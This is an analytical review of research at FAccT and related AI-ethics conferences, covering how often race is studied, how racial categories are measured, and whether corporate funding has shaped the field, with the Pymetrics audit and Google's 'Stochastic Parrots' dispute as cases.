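The most recent figures come from Silva and Oduro, who used a language model to sort papers by whether race was central, substantial, incidental or absent. They counted race as incidental if it was only an attribute in a dataset. Across all ten conferences, they found 254 race-focused papers. Of these, 139 appeared at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity and access, and made up 8% of the 1,708 papers at those three. Even if all 139 had appeared at FAccT and AIES, they would have made up less than 9% of the papers at those two.

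A second language model agreed with 96% of the race-focused labels. It rechecked only papers that the first model had labelled race-focused, so it could catch papers that were wrongly included but not papers that were missed. The count also leaves out papers that discuss race only in the body of the text, because both models saw only titles and abstracts. But even if the first model missed as many papers as it found, race would still be a main subject of only about one paper in six.

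Silva and Oduro argue that AI research neglects anti-Black racism, so a low count of papers about race supports their argument. Lenders and Oloo also found that few papers focused on race, even though they complained that race and gender were crowding out groups such as disabled people. Since two teams with nearly opposite complaints found similarly low numbers, it is less likely that either team's views produced the result.

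The number of race-focused ethics papers at the ten conferences grew from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, but ethics research as a whole grew about as fast, so the race-focused share stayed between 5% and 7% every year. This bears on whether the protests of 2020 changed the research itself, which the previous section left open. Researchers wrote more papers about race after the protests, but they also wrote more about the rest of AI ethics. The series starts in 2020, so it can't rule out an earlier rise.

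### Why race can seem more prominent than it is

Race gets far more attention at the specialist conferences than elsewhere in AI research. Silva and Oduro found race-focused papers at these rates:

| Type of conference | All papers | Race-focused papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) | 1,708 | 139 | 8.1% |
| Language software (three conferences) | 14,605 | 85 | 0.6% |
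| Machine learning (four conferences) | 52,977 | 30 | 0.06% |

They looked for race only in papers they had classed as ethics or safety, so the figures in the last two rows may be slightly low. Still, a researcher who usually attends machine-learning conferences would hear much more about race at FAccT, and could easily conclude that it was the main subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, also list racial disparity among the terms that distinguish FAccT and AIES papers from AI safety papers.

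Judged by citations, race was a recognisable specialism within a much broader field. Laufer and colleagues studied FAccT papers and the works directly linked to them by citation, using software to find communities of papers that cite each other heavily. "Racial disparities" was one of the ten largest communities. The others included explainability, privacy and security, recommendation software, and fairness in machine learning.

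The boundaries between these communities are loose, however. *Gender Shades* was the most-cited paper in the community on bias in computer vision, so some of the best-known work related to race falls outside the community named after race. The field's most familiar examples, COMPAS, *Gender Shades* and the health algorithm, all involve race or skin colour, so someone who knows the field mainly through them would reasonably overestimate how much of its research is about race.

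### Race and gender

Chien and colleagues found 49 different sensitive attributes in the 139 papers with formal definitions of fairness, ranging from legally protected ones to others such as income. Gender was the most common, followed by race and then age. This is the most direct evidence on the two conferences, and it covers 2018 to 2022. The ranking applies to mathematical fairness papers and may not hold for legal or historical work.

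Two reviews of neighbouring research found a wide gap. *WEIRD Audits?* (2024) reviews audits of online platforms such as search engines and freelance marketplaces. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reviews ten years of work on bias in AI and language models.

| Review | Studies counted | Included gender | Included race |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WEIRD Audits?* | 46 audits that examined group attributes | 38 (83%) | 17 (37%) |
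| *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* | 189 papers on bias | 151 (80%) | 57 (30%) |

Neither review is limited to FAccT and AIES, and a study could count under both headings. In the second review, 34 of the 189 papers looked at gender and race or ethnicity together, while 58 were about gender alone.

Whether a review counts sex and gender together can affect how they rank against race. Chien and colleagues combined them because many papers used the terms interchangeably. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) counts them separately, following each paper's wording, which makes each look smaller beside race. It compares fairness experiments up to 2021 with 2023 papers from FAccT and a large machine-learning conference. Sex, gender and race were the most common attributes in both periods, and none of the 2023 experiments used religion.

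Gender leads partly because researchers have the data to study it. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* notes that popular labelled datasets often record people as male or female and contain no other information about social groups. Many researchers also argue that a method for reducing gender bias should work for other kinds of bias.

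## What do the papers mean by race, and does it hold outside the United States?

Two studies can both report a gap between Black and white people but classify people by race in different ways. One may use people's own answers, while the other uses a police clerk's opinion or a guess from surnames. FAccT papers often don't explain which method they use, and most of their racial categories come from the United States.

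### Ways to record race

A person's racial identity may differ from the box they tick on a form, and both may differ from the race a stranger sees. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019), a FAT* 2020 paper by researchers at Google, borrows a sociologist's list of these meanings of race and the uses of each. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) compares ways of collecting demographic data. The table draws on both papers.

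| Source of the racial label | Who decides | Useful for studying | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The person | Voting, identity, rates of illness | Many people decline to answer |
| Official record | An agency, by its own rules | How that agency treats people | Agencies use different rules and may not write them down |
| Observer's label | Someone who sees the person or a photo | Discrimination based on appearance | Expensive, and less accurate than asking |
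| Inference from name and address | Software | Large datasets with no record of race | More mistakes for some groups than others |
| Skin type | An observer with a colour scale | Cameras and face software | People of one race have many skin tones |

*Gender Shades* used the last method. Researchers studying COMPAS relied on official records. ProPublica's Jeff Larson told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how Broward County had classified defendants by race. Some police forces ask people their race, while others copy it from state records or let an officer decide. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, found that a person's recorded race could change even within a single jurisdiction.

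The method used to classify people by race can change the size of the gap in acceptance rates. An imaginary letting agency has 200 applicants, 100 who identify as Black and 100 who identify as white. Its staff judge race by appearance and see 20 of the Black applicants as white. They accept 30% of the people they see as Black and 60% of those they see as white. An auditor uses software to guess each applicant's race. The software labels 100 people as Black: 70 of the 80 Black applicants whom staff see as Black, 10 of the 20 Black applicants whom staff see as white, and 20 applicants who identify as white.

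| Race according to | Black applicants accepted | White applicants accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's staff | 24 of 80 (30%) | 72 of 120 (60%) | 30 points |
| The applicants | 36 of 100 (36%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 24 points |
| The software | 39 of 100 (39%) | 57 of 100 (57%) | 18 points |

The agency accepted the same 96 people each time. The first row best describes how staff behave, because they act on what they see. The second shows how people who identify as Black fare overall. The third understates both gaps because the software's mistakes mix the two groups.

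### Guessing race from names and addresses

Software of this kind is common because companies often don't know their customers' race. Andrus and Villeneuve note that in many fields the law forbids asking about race but not using an estimate of it to check for discrimination. The best-known method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it, and American regulators adopted it to audit lenders, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026).

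BISG combines two kinds of census figures, how common a surname is within each racial group and which groups live in an area:

P(race given surname and area) is proportional to P(surname given race) × P(race given area)

If 2 in 1,000 Black people and 1 in 1,000 white people have a certain surname, an area of 10,000 people that is 20% Black and 80% white would be expected to have 4 Black and 8 white residents with that name. A resident with the name therefore has a one in three chance of being Black. In an area that is 60% Black and 40% white, the chance is three in four.

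The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames have nothing to do with where people live. That is doubtful for a group as broad as Asian Americans, since families from Vietnam and India have different surnames and often live in different places. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that census surname files also leave out many minority surnames because they are rare.

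*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG misclassifies about 15% of people in Florida's voter records. It often labels members of minorities in wealthy neighbourhoods as white, and such errors can exaggerate a gap between racial groups. Suppose a bank approves 80% of white applicants, 80% of Black applicants in a rich area and 50% of Black applicants elsewhere. If a fifth of the Black applicants live in the rich area and BISG labels them all white, the measured gap is 30 percentage points, but the true gap is 24. *STRATA* cites research on small-business lending by Greenwald and colleagues in which such errors distorted the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

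Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, raised this problem at FAT* in 2019. Later papers proved that better software can't fully solve it. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that researchers generally can't determine a disparity from stand-ins for race alone. Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information*, proved a similar result for systems that rank people.

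For example, a bank has 100 applicants, BISG gives each of them a 50% chance of being Black, and the bank approves 60. It might have approved 30 of 50 Black applicants and 30 of 50 white ones, which is no gap, or 10 of 50 Black applicants and all 50 white ones. The auditor has the same data in both cases and needs either an extra assumption or some people's actual race to tell them apart.

Researchers are still trying to improve the method. *ℓBISG* (October 2026) uses separate name lists for each racial group. Its county-level estimates were less biased than those of standard BISG for Black and white voters in both Florida and North Carolina. For Hispanic and Asian voters, they were less biased in Florida but more biased in North Carolina, where the lists were poorer.

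### What 60 FAccT papers did

The best evidence on how FAccT researchers define race comes from Abdu and colleagues. They excluded the five extended abstracts in their collection of early FAccT papers because these have little room to explain a choice of categories. Amina Abdu read the other 60 papers line by line and recorded how each described race, which categories it used and any reason it gave for them.

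Twenty-four of the papers had no racial categories, because the researchers mentioned race only as an example or discussed it as a general idea. Another 12 treated race as an abstract variable that a later user could fill in with any groups. The remaining 24 named specific categories and together divided people in 14 different ways. The most common division was Black and white, in 11 papers. Others compared white people with everyone else, or Black people with everyone else. Eight papers had more than two races, and none used exactly the categories of the US census.

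Only three of these 24 papers explained how they handled people of more than one race. One put them in a "mixed" group, one put them under "other" and one left them out. Four papers used more than one set of racial categories, and only one explained why. Abdu and colleagues warned that this freedom to choose categories would let a researcher pick ones that hide a gap between racial groups, although they did not show that anyone had done so.

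Of the 60 papers, 13 gave a reason for how they divided people, including 9 of the 24 with specific categories. Some reasons were practical. One team kept the categories in the Los Angeles city attorney's records because the data came that way. Another explained that some fairness algorithms can handle only two groups. Dwork and colleagues had no demographic data for part of their 2018 paper, so they used the first column with two possible values instead. That is harmless when testing whether an algorithm runs, but such a test can't provide evidence about discrimination.

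American law was the most common influence on how race was defined. In 27 papers (45%), researchers described race as a legally protected characteristic, often in a list with sex, religion and disability. Researchers treated it as a matter of personal identity in only about 7% of papers. Abdu and colleagues argued that computer science was an equally important influence, because its researchers like methods that work for any group. For example, the field's catch-all term "sensitive attribute" comes from privacy research, where it means something a person would not want others to know.

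Abdu and colleagues' count of stated values only partly supports this argument. Half of the papers stressed performance, such as accuracy or speed, but only 20% stressed generality, and the same share stressed social context. The 12 papers that left race abstract are better evidence of a preference for generality. One person did all the coding, and the papers are from FAccT's first three years. Abdu and colleagues thought the conference had since become more critical of its own methods.

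### Is race something a person has?

Two FAT* papers had already objected to treating race as a fixed fact about a person. One was *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), by Sebastian Benthall, who criticized the first FAT*, and the sociologist Bruce Haynes. They argued that American racial categories began as a way to rank people and that governments have changed them repeatedly. The 1890 census had a category for people who were "one-fourth black", but by 1930 any known African ancestry made a person "Negro". In 1923 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to an Indian-born man on the ground that he was Caucasian but not white.

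Benthall and Haynes thought this history left designers with a dilemma. A system that ignores race will learn from an unequal society and repeat its inequalities, but one that uses racial labels, even to correct unfairness, will help preserve categories originally created to rank people. They recommended recording who assigned each racial label in a dataset, when and in what circumstances.

They also sketched a way to avoid racial labels altogether, starting from a standard index of segregation:

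D = ½ × the sum, over all areas, of |share of white residents living there − share of Black residents living there|

If a city has two districts, and 80% of white residents but only 20% of Black residents live in the first, the segregation index D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. Complete segregation would give 1. Benthall and Haynes wanted software to identify segregated groups from data on appearance, class and ancestry, and then to treat those groups alike. Their method would follow local patterns of segregation instead of applying a national list of racial categories. But it would need information, possibly including photographs, that many people might find more intrusive than a question about their race.

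Hanna and colleagues agreed with this account of the problem but rejected the proposed solution. They argued that even if racial categories are human inventions, people still act on them, so a measure of discrimination has to use them. Groups based on where people live might suit a study of housing but make little sense in a study of policing or hiring. Hanna and colleagues also expected people to read the new groups as races, just as many customers of genetic ancestry tests read their results as racial despite scientists' warnings.

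"Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness" describes race as a "structural, institutional, and relational phenomenon". On this view, race describes how laws, employers, police forces and neighbours have treated people, as well as something about the people themselves. Group fairness measures leave out that treatment. A bank can equalise approval rates for Black and white applicants with the same formula it would use for any other two groups, without anyone asking why one group has less money.

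Hanna and colleagues therefore wanted more research on racism and less on race as a variable. Their example was a survey by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine, the systems had taken in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. Richardson's team showed this without a racial label for anyone in the data. The survey gives strong grounds to distrust the systems, but measuring how much their predictions harmed Black residents would still require those labels.

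### The case for keeping the categories

That need is the main argument for continuing to record race. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault in the health algorithm only because the hospital knew which patients were Black. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but many local and state agencies left it out. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, these omissions hid how badly the virus was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities until the data improved.

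In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Jennifer Mickel, then at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed keeping the categories and documenting them better. The paper offers a questionnaire called CIRCSheets for people who build datasets or models. Its questions include who decided each person's race, what happens to people with more than one, and whether anyone will use the data in another country. When Mickel tried it on COMPAS, many of the answers were unknown. Recording that these facts are missing can stop later researchers from assuming they exist.

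Mickel also tested how much the choice of groups matters by training models on different parts of the COMPAS data and checking each on the same defendants. The table shows three of her six models.

| Groups in the training data | False positives, Black defendants | False positives, white defendants | Accuracy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39.7% | 15.2% | 67.8% |
| White and Hispanic | 34.8% | 12.3% | 67.7% |
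| Black and Hispanic | 41.6% | 16.9% | 67.4% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, while the false positive rate for Black defendants moved by almost seven points. Mickel concluded that a vague category such as "non-white" can hide real differences, because its effect depends on who is in it. The gap between Black and white defendants was more stable, at 21 to 25 points in all six models, because both rates tended to rise and fall together. Some of the movement may be chance, since *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* found that models trained on this data vary considerably.

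### The risks of collecting the data

Better records can also harm the people in them. Andrus and Villeneuve, of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit in San Francisco, did not oppose collecting demographic data, but they wanted researchers to weigh the risks first. One risk is that someone will reuse the data. The US government built a tool called PATTERN in 2019 to predict reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020 officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it in deciding which prisoners to send home because of the pandemic, although nobody had collected the data for that purpose.

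Racial labels that help auditors find discrimination can also make it easier to discriminate, as happened at Facebook. The company did not ask its American users their race, but it inferred an "ethnic affinity" from the pages and posts they engaged with and let advertisers choose audiences on that basis. As Benthall and Haynes recount, ProPublica found that advertisers could use the feature to keep Black, Hispanic and Asian users from seeing housing adverts, which is illegal. Facebook withdrew the feature.

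Andrus and Villeneuve also considered harm to whole communities. Groups that the police or welfare agencies already watch closely have reason to distrust another request for information, even one made in the name of fairness. A broad category can also hide the people who most need attention. Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* gives the example of the Hmong, a Southeast Asian people who face severe disadvantage in the United States but whom statistics often group with all other Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. BISG can't separate them because it uses only the census's six groups.

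Companies have their own reasons to be cautious about collecting demographic data, since a firm that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it may have created evidence for a lawsuit. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), which draws on interviews with people who work on fairness in industry, reports that legal scholars have called for rules that provide for collecting demographic data for audits. Andrus and Villeneuve preferred to start with what affected communities want, and pointed to the movement for Indigenous data sovereignty as a model for deciding what to collect. Rieke, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note in *Imperfect Inferences* that some sceptics think demographic data mostly encourages small adjustments to algorithms that need more radical change.

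### How American is the data?

Even a careful definition of race may not work in another country. Mickel gives the example of "Black", a category in the United States, South Africa and Australia. A person with one Black and one white parent would usually count as Black in the United States but as "coloured" in South Africa. In Australia, Aboriginal people count as Black, though they would not in the United States. If a developer trained a model on Australian data and used it in Texas, the column labelled "Black" would cover a different group of people in each place.

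In *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023), Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues at Nokia Bell Labs in Cambridge, England, measured how much FAccT relies on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. They collected 416 papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept the 128 that used data about people and made clear which country those people came from.

| People in the data came from | Papers | Share |
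|---|---|---|
| Western countries only | 108 | 84% |
| Non-Western countries only | 9 | 7% |
| Both | 11 | 9% |

In 63% of the papers, all the people studied came from the United States. FAccT was somewhat narrower than CHI, a large conference in the neighbouring field of how people use computers, where 76% of papers had only Western participants. The 63% figure excludes the other 288 FAccT papers, many of which had no data on people.

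Septiandri and colleagues also calculated that Americans made up 93.6% of all participants, but that figure overstates how American the research was. They counted a dataset again each time a paper used it, so a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, used in 13 papers, counted as 13,000 participants. Large American surveys dominate the total. Adult Income appeared in 23 papers and COMPAS in 21. The shares of papers are therefore more informative than the share of participants.

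Of the 128 papers, 90 relied entirely on free datasets, which may partly explain why they included few people from outside the West. Researchers who ran their own interviews and surveys included slightly more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Persuading researchers to collect new data might therefore not change much if they recruit people close to home.

### Caste, religion and data in India

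Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, examined what happens when researchers apply these ideas in a different society. Among 138 FAccT papers from 2019 and 2020, they found only one that dealt substantially with a non-Western setting, a study of predictive policing in New Delhi. The team, at Google Research, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had worked with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice for at least ten years. They also studied news reports and policy documents about AI in India.

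Sambasivan and colleagues listed caste, gender, religion, disability, class, sexuality and ethnicity as lines of discrimination in India, where race is not the main one. Caste is a ranked social identity that people inherit. About 17% of Indians are Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, and 8% are Adivasis, members of Indigenous peoples. Muslims make up 14% of the population. People from the north-east, about 4% of the population, face racist insults and attacks because of how they look.

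Some methods from American research partly carry over to India. Surnames often reveal caste or religion, so software could guess them. Addresses are less helpful, because slums and expensive houses often share a postcode, whereas American postcodes still reflect a history of segregation. A version of BISG for India would therefore lose much of the information the original relies on. Skin colour is also a weaker guide to group membership than in the United States, and the Fitzpatrick scale does not capture the range of Indian skin tones well.

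The mathematics of fairness is easier to apply outside the United States. Formulas for comparing error rates work as well for Dalits and Brahmins as for Black and white Americans, which is an advantage of the abstraction that Abdu and colleagues criticised. But the formulas require data, and interviewees told Sambasivan and colleagues that figures on jobs, schooling and imprisonment by group were often not public. Half of India's population had no internet access, and those people were mostly women, villagers and Adivasis.

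Fairness measures also depend on each record describing one person, which is often not the case in India. Women borrow phones from relatives, and many people change their numbers frequently. One interviewee had found women taking out and repaying loans in the names of male relatives because they expected a credit model to be biased against them. A lender comparing repayment by men and women would then attribute some of the women's repayments to men, and so would an audit based on the same data.

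Attempts to adapt a system can go wrong in the same way. A company that supplied face recognition to police stations in eight Indian states retrained a Western model on photos of film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned. Adding more local photos had worked for some companies after *Gender Shades*, but these photos did not represent the wider population.

India also has its own legal idea of fairness. Its constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas for Dalits, Adivasis and other disadvantaged groups, whereas American courts have banned various kinds of quota. Nearly all the interviewees suggested reservations as a model for algorithms. Such a system would start from the share of places each group receives, so equal error rates, the main issue in the COMPAS dispute, would matter less. Elsewhere, people may not put fairness first. Sambasivan and colleagues note that Aboriginal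 leaders in Australia emphasise reconciliation in their political goals.

These interviews can't show how common each problem is, and the experts spoke on behalf of communities that many of them may not belong to. But the interviews are good evidence that a researcher who starts from an American dataset could overlook the problems. Sambasivan and colleagues also warned that adjusting a model's results for Indian groups could be "window dressing" if the people it harms have no way to complain. One interviewee described a blind passenger who booked a ride through an app and wanted to pay electronically. The driver insisted on cash and drove off, and the passenger had no way to report it.

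## Who funds and writes the research, and has that steered the agenda?

Technology companies have helped pay for FAccT since its first meeting, and their employees write, review and select papers there. Some critics believe this has shaped the research. They think companies like to fund work on bias because bias looks like a fault engineers can repair, while asking whether a company should sell a product at all, or how governments should regulate it, threatens profits more.

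The critics argue that company money encourages researchers to treat racism as a gap between two error rates, not that race gets too much attention. Lists of sponsors and authors' employers can show that companies were present, but to show that companies influenced the research, critics would need evidence that people would otherwise have studied something else or reached different conclusions.

### The comparison with tobacco

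*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which AIES published in 2021, compared technology companies with the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer grew, American tobacco companies placed a letter in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with those protecting public health. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 was boasting of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

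Most of that money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people in charge of funding, who were often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive and paid for studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the science was good, so a funder can evidently steer a field away from a question without anyone faking a result.

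Abdalla and Abdalla saw a similar pattern in technology. As public opinion turned against the big companies in the late 2010s, the companies published ethical principles and paid for research on ethics. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon were among the founders of the Partnership on AI, the non-profit whose work on demographic data is discussed in the previous section. Access Now, a human rights group, later left the partnership because it had found no sign that membership changed how companies behaved. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation also funded a $20 million programme on "fairness in AI". This programme is some of the paper's best evidence for the charge, because Amazon was paying for research on fairness itself.

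To measure how common company money was, Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received awards or grants from any of 14 large technology companies at any point in their careers. They then repeated the count, including past jobs and funding for graduate study. The table leaves out professors who had published too little information to classify.

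| Professors | Had an award or grant from a large technology company | Had any financial tie to one |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Work on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Had published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Professors who had published on AI ethics were no more likely to have won company money than AI professors in general. They were somewhat more likely to have a tie of any kind, but this is weak evidence because there were only 33 of them and the two groups overlap. Another 16 ethics professors were left out for lack of information. If none of them had won company money, the share of ethics professors who had would fall from 58% to 39%.

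These figures are good evidence that technology companies were present in the field, but not that they influenced it, because Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors chose to study. They acknowledged that they could not prove any company meant to sway research. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the release of internal documents, but no lawsuit had done the same for technology companies.

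Abdalla and Abdalla chose the comparison with tobacco partly for its shock value. They acknowledged that most people think technology has done more good than harm, and that it is harder to show an algorithm damaging a democracy than a cigarette killing a smoker. Researchers may need a company's permission to study its systems, so cutting ties could make critical work harder. Colleagues who read early versions of the paper could not see how funding might sway them, and thought peer review was protection enough. Medical journals had peer review too, but health researchers still did not consider tobacco money safe.

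Another problem with the analogy is that tobacco companies paid for research that drew attention away from cigarettes, whereas studies of bias often draw attention to a company's own product. *Gender Shades* named Microsoft, and Gebru was working at Microsoft Research when it came out. Google employees wrote both the paper calling for a critical race methodology and the study of fairness in India. Companies were therefore paying the salaries of people who argued against treating bias as a technical problem, although they may have tolerated those papers because the papers did them little harm.

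Differences between conferences also don't fit a simple version of the charge that company money steered research toward bias. Abdalla and Abdalla found that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference formerly called NIPS, had recently had more than five large technology companies as top-level sponsors. Yet race is a far rarer subject at machine-learning conferences than at FAccT. Companies sponsor NeurIPS for other reasons, such as recruitment, but their money has not made bias a leading subject there. In addition, the fairness workshops that led to FAT* started with a request from the White House.

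### An audit that the company paid for

*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) looks closely at a 2021 FAccT paper in which Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited hiring software sold by Pymetrics. The software gives job applicants tasks similar to those in an IQ test and scores how closely the applicants resemble an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics helped fund the university team and set the limits of the audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, and its chief executive was the last author, a position that computer scientists often give to the senior member of a team.

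The auditors tested the software against the 80% rule for hiring, which Sweeney had borrowed to judge adverts, and it passed. Software can pass and still favour one group. If it recommends 50% of white applicants and 41% of Black applicants, the ratio is 82%, so it passes. The rule also doesn't measure how well the software chooses employees. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

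Young and colleagues objected that the company had chosen the definition of fairness and the authors had accepted it. They doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. Reviewers could not see the authors' names, so they may not have known who was involved. Wilson sat on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper.

In the auditors' defence, they disclosed the money and the terms in their published paper, and stated there that Pymetrics did not alter the methods or results. The arrangement also gave them access to source code that outsiders rarely see. Young and colleagues did not show that any result was wrong, and they disclosed a social relationship with the founder of a Pymetrics competitor.

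This case is better evidence that funders steer research than any count of grants, because a company limited the questions that researchers asked about bias and then used the answer to sell its product. But Young and colleagues picked it as an example, so it can't show how common such deals are. In medicine, researchers have compared large numbers of drug trials and found that company-funded ones tend to favour the sponsor's product, even when the methods are sound. Young and colleagues cited that work but did not make a similar comparison of FAccT papers.

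Young and colleagues also described companies as a familiar presence at FAccT. At least nine members of its steering committee listed a technology company as their employer. In Barcelona in 2020, Facebook hosted a reception in a restaurant that Young and colleagues compared to a wine cave. Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop for a fair of home-made magazines, where groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had tables. Young and colleagues worried that the fair made Google look radical, but company money had also brought critics in, and they called the fair FAccT's most successful example of featuring activists.

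They made three demands of FAccT:

- Go beyond asking individual authors to disclose their funding, and lead the ACM in building a public record of who funds each laboratory and department.
- Make room for many more activists and advocates, perhaps even a majority of participants, and pay some of them to advise on what would make the conference useful to them.
- Stage open disagreement through debates, add subjects such as funding and conflicts of interest to the town hall meeting, and move critical workshops from the margins into the main programme.

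### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

The best-known case of a company interfering with a FAccT paper began in the autumn of 2020. Emily Bender of the University of Washington, Timnit Gebru of Google and several colleagues had submitted "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict words. They argued that companies were building ever larger models without first weighing the risks. Training used a lot of energy, they wrote, and the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit from the models. The title compares a language model to a parrot because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without understanding them. They were describing the models of 2020, which were far less capable than today's.

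Bender, Gebru and their colleagues argued that a huge collection of text is not necessarily diverse. OpenAI had trained its GPT-2 model on web pages that Reddit users linked to, and a survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. At most 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. Filters that delete pages containing sexual words could also delete places where gay and transgender people write about their own lives. A model trained on such text would repeat its prejudices, and poor documentation would make them hard to trace. The researchers recommended choosing and documenting training text carefully, even if that meant smaller collections.

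In November, managers at Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected and why, and offered to arrange a leaving date if it refused. Around the same time, she emailed colleagues criticising Google's diversity efforts. On 2 December, Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately, and cited that email as conduct unfit for a manager.

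Gebru says that Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, described her departure as a resignation. He wrote that the authors had given internal reviewers only a day before the conference deadline, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

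Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, also worked on the paper and is listed on it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February. The company said she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequality at Google, and about its treatment of Gebru.

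FAccT published the paper in March 2021 with four names on it. A note at the end says that seven people wrote it, but some had to remove their names on their employer's orders. That month FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship in protest at the two departures, according to *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*, an article by Klaudia Jaźwińska for CITP, a Princeton research centre. FAccT kept its funding from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google.

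The case partly supports the charge. Google's managers tried to keep a critical paper from appearing under the company's name, and one of Dean's complaints was that it left out research on reducing bias. He apparently wanted the paper to present bias as a problem that engineers were already solving. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", so the pressure probably reached other papers. Outsiders can't know what employees toned down or decided not to write.

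But Google's objection to this paper suggests that it did not see bias research as a harmless distraction. Google also failed to stop FAccT from publishing the paper, and the organisers gave up a sponsor. Google had power over the authors because it employed them, and a conference cannot remove that power by refusing sponsorship.

### FAccT's rules and today's sponsors

FAccT tightened its sponsorship rules after the dispute. Its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* for 2021 did not mention a committee vote on sponsors, while its *Sponsorship Benefits* page for 2022 had a section on approving them. In the 2022 vote, the steering committee rejected Google and Meta but accepted Amazon and DeepMind.

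The executive committee then asked two of the conference's leading members to review the policy. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, suspected that committee members were rejecting companies with recent bad publicity and accepting others that were much the same. They published what each sponsor had given in 2022:

| Sponsor | Amount each |
|---|---|
| Amazon, DeepMind, Sony AI, Luminate (a foundation) | $75,000 |
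| Sloan Foundation | $20,000 |
| LG, Naver, Twitter, MacArthur Foundation | $10,000 |
| Microsoft | $5,000 |

Sponsors gave $365,000, almost half the cost of the conference, and 71% of that came from companies. Registration fees brought in $187,000, less than the $336,500 spent on the venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM fee. The conference also spent $270,000 on travel support, accessibility grants, its diversity scholars and a community keynote. Without sponsors, the people most likely to lose out would be students, activists and researchers from poorer countries, whom Young and colleagues wanted to see more of.

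Barocas and Hildebrandt listed six risks of sponsorship, including a distorted research agenda and dependence on sponsors' money. They doubted that foundations were a clean alternative. Many foundations are funded by fortunes made in industry and invest in the same companies, and a conference that asks them for money competes with campaign groups that can't turn to business. Taking company money might also act as a rough tax on the firms that cause the problems.

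Under FAccT's current *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors have no say over papers, speakers, committees or prizes, and all contributions go into one fund that sponsors cannot direct. Steering committee members get at least a week to object to a proposed sponsor, and two objections lead to a vote. If enough members vote, the sponsor is accepted unless a majority of those who express a view reject it. The policy also states that taking an organisation's money doesn't mean endorsing it, as the review had recommended. The review had also recommended publishing the budget online with each sponsor's contribution, but FAccT promises only to share budget details at its town hall meeting and on its members' Slack.

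These rules make it difficult for a sponsor to buy a place in the programme, but money can have subtler effects. Jaźwińska argued that companies help decide which conferences are prestigious by choosing which ones to fund, and so influence where researchers send their work. This is plausible but hard to test at FAccT, because the conference has had company money every year.

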